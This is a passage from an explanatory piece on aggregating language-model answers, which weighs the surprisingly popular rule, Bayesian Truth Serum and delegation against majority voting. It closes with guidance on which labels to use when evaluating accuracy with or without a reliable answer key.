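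Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is Harrisburg). Suppose 80% of people say yes and predict that 95% will say yes. The other 20% know the right answer but predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 · 0.95 + 0.2 · 0.80 = 0.92. Only 80% say yes, which is less than predicted, so the method selects "no".

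The rule works here because the people who know the answer also know that most others don't. It fails if nobody knows the right answer, or if those who do can't predict the mistake.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested it on five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. They drew 25 answers per question and asked each model what percentage of language models would answer yes. The table compares the surprisingly popular answer with the same model's majority answer at a temperature of 1.

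| Test | Questions | Change in accuracy, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (yes-or-no part) | 35 | −2.3 to +5.2 points |
| BoolQ (facts) | 100 | −1.1 to +2.2 points |
| Predict-the-Future (forecasts) | 100 | −1.7 to +5.0 points |
| Com2Sense (common sense, four models) | 100 | −1.8 to +6.1 points |

The test had so few questions that the intervals for the individual scores extend roughly 7 to 15 points either way. The rule may still have helped or hurt modestly, but it didn't produce a large, consistent gain.

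The Com2Sense gains need particular caution. GPT-OSS-20B's single outputs were right 62.5% of the time, but its majority answers were right only 38.9% of the time. Both figures can be true only if most of the wrong majorities were close votes. But the majority answer changed in only 1.5% of cases between temperatures of 0.7 and 1, which suggests that few votes were close, so the two figures may not be comparable.

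The paper's accounts of Humanity's Last Exam also seem to conflict. The main text reports that the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time, while an appendix reports large gains from choosing the surprisingly popular answer on the same questions. The first result implies that the surprisingly popular answer was right about 20% of the time. This is well below guessing but above the 5.7% accuracy the paper gives for these questions, so both accounts could be true for the pooled models. The table shows no large gains for single models. The 80% is also less impressive than it looks, because reversing every answer on yes-or-no questions with 5.7% accuracy gives 94.3%.

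### Why the rule can fail for language models

Ai and colleagues calculated predictions from how often the models had agreed on other questions, instead of asking the models for them. Suppose two models are always right and two others guess between two answers. On one question, both accurate models choose the right answer and both guessers choose the wrong one.

The accurate models always agree with each other, so the method's expected vote counts are 2.33 for the right answer and 1.67 for the wrong one. Each answer gets two votes, and the wrong one wins because it has more votes than expected. The rule penalises the accurate models for agreeing, although their agreement is the best evidence available.

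Over all possible answers in this example, the surprisingly popular rule is right 75% of the time and a majority vote with random tie-breaking is right 87.5% of the time. More generally, Ai and colleagues prove that if models make independent errors and do at least as well as guessing, the right answer's average advantage is at least as large under majority voting as under the surprisingly popular rule. This doesn't mean that majority voting is better on every question.

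Their alternative, inverse surprising popularity, calculates how many votes each answer would be expected to get if every model had given a different answer. In the example, the right answer has an expected count of only 1.67 and now wins. The method beat the plain majority by 0.5 to 1.1 points on UltraFeedback, MMLU and ARMMAN. It depends on some models being more accurate than others, so it is of little use for repeated outputs from one model.

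In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested the surprisingly popular rule and several related rules, known as Bayesian Truth Serum, on 871 code-review questions with four language models. All were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. For the surprisingly popular rule, the reported p-value of 0.0078 is what the test would give if the rule had changed eight right answers to wrong ones and no wrong answers to right ones. Eight answers would be 0.9% of the questions, which fits the reported gap. The Bayesian Truth Serum rules had calibration errors 21% to 32% lower than the majority vote. Liu attributes both results to the rules pulling scores towards the middle, which reduces overconfidence but can also change a right answer. The rules may therefore be more useful for adjusting a confidence score than for choosing an answer.

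*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* tests a different way to combine repeated outputs. It divides them into 16 groups of eight, and a group whose outputs disagree passes part of its vote to groups with similar reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 40.7% to 42.2%. Among the 8,099 questions without a near-unanimous vote, the method corrected a wrong majority answer on 366 and replaced a correct one with a wrong answer on 185.

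Some of that gain may come from how the paper measures the majority. Each group casts one vote for its most common answer, so a group that splits five to three counts as much as a unanimous one. Delegation restores some of the lost information by giving unanimous groups more weight, and a simple count of all 128 outputs might do the same. At least one of the 16 groups had the right answer on only 44.7% of the questions, so no way of combining the groups' answers could have exceeded that accuracy.

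### Which label to use

The choice of method depends on whether the evaluator has a reliable answer key and, if not, whether experts can check a random sample. Any doubtful key is worth keeping as a predictor, even if experts can check only a small part of it.

| Situation | Label to use | Claim it supports | Figures to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable key | Key labels for single outputs, M for a system that votes | How often outputs or voted answers are right, and whether a confidence signal predicts this | A and M with intervals, K, the rules for ties and unreadable outputs, and the AUROC of the signal against the matching label |
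| Doubtful key | Expert labels on a random sample of all questions, combined with the key's labels on the rest | Average accuracy after allowing for errors in the key | Scores before and after correction, the number of questions checked, and errors in the key and the grader separately |
| No key, small expert budget | Expert labels on a random sample, combined with C or a better predictor on the rest | Average accuracy, but not which unaudited answers are right | The PPI estimate and the audit-only estimate, both with intervals, the numbers of audited and unaudited questions, and λ |
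| No key and no experts | Agreement labels | How stable the answers are and, if each question has one right answer, an upper limit on A | C, the share of agreeing pairs, K, the number of ties and agreement with other models, but no accuracy, calibration error or AUROC for correctness |
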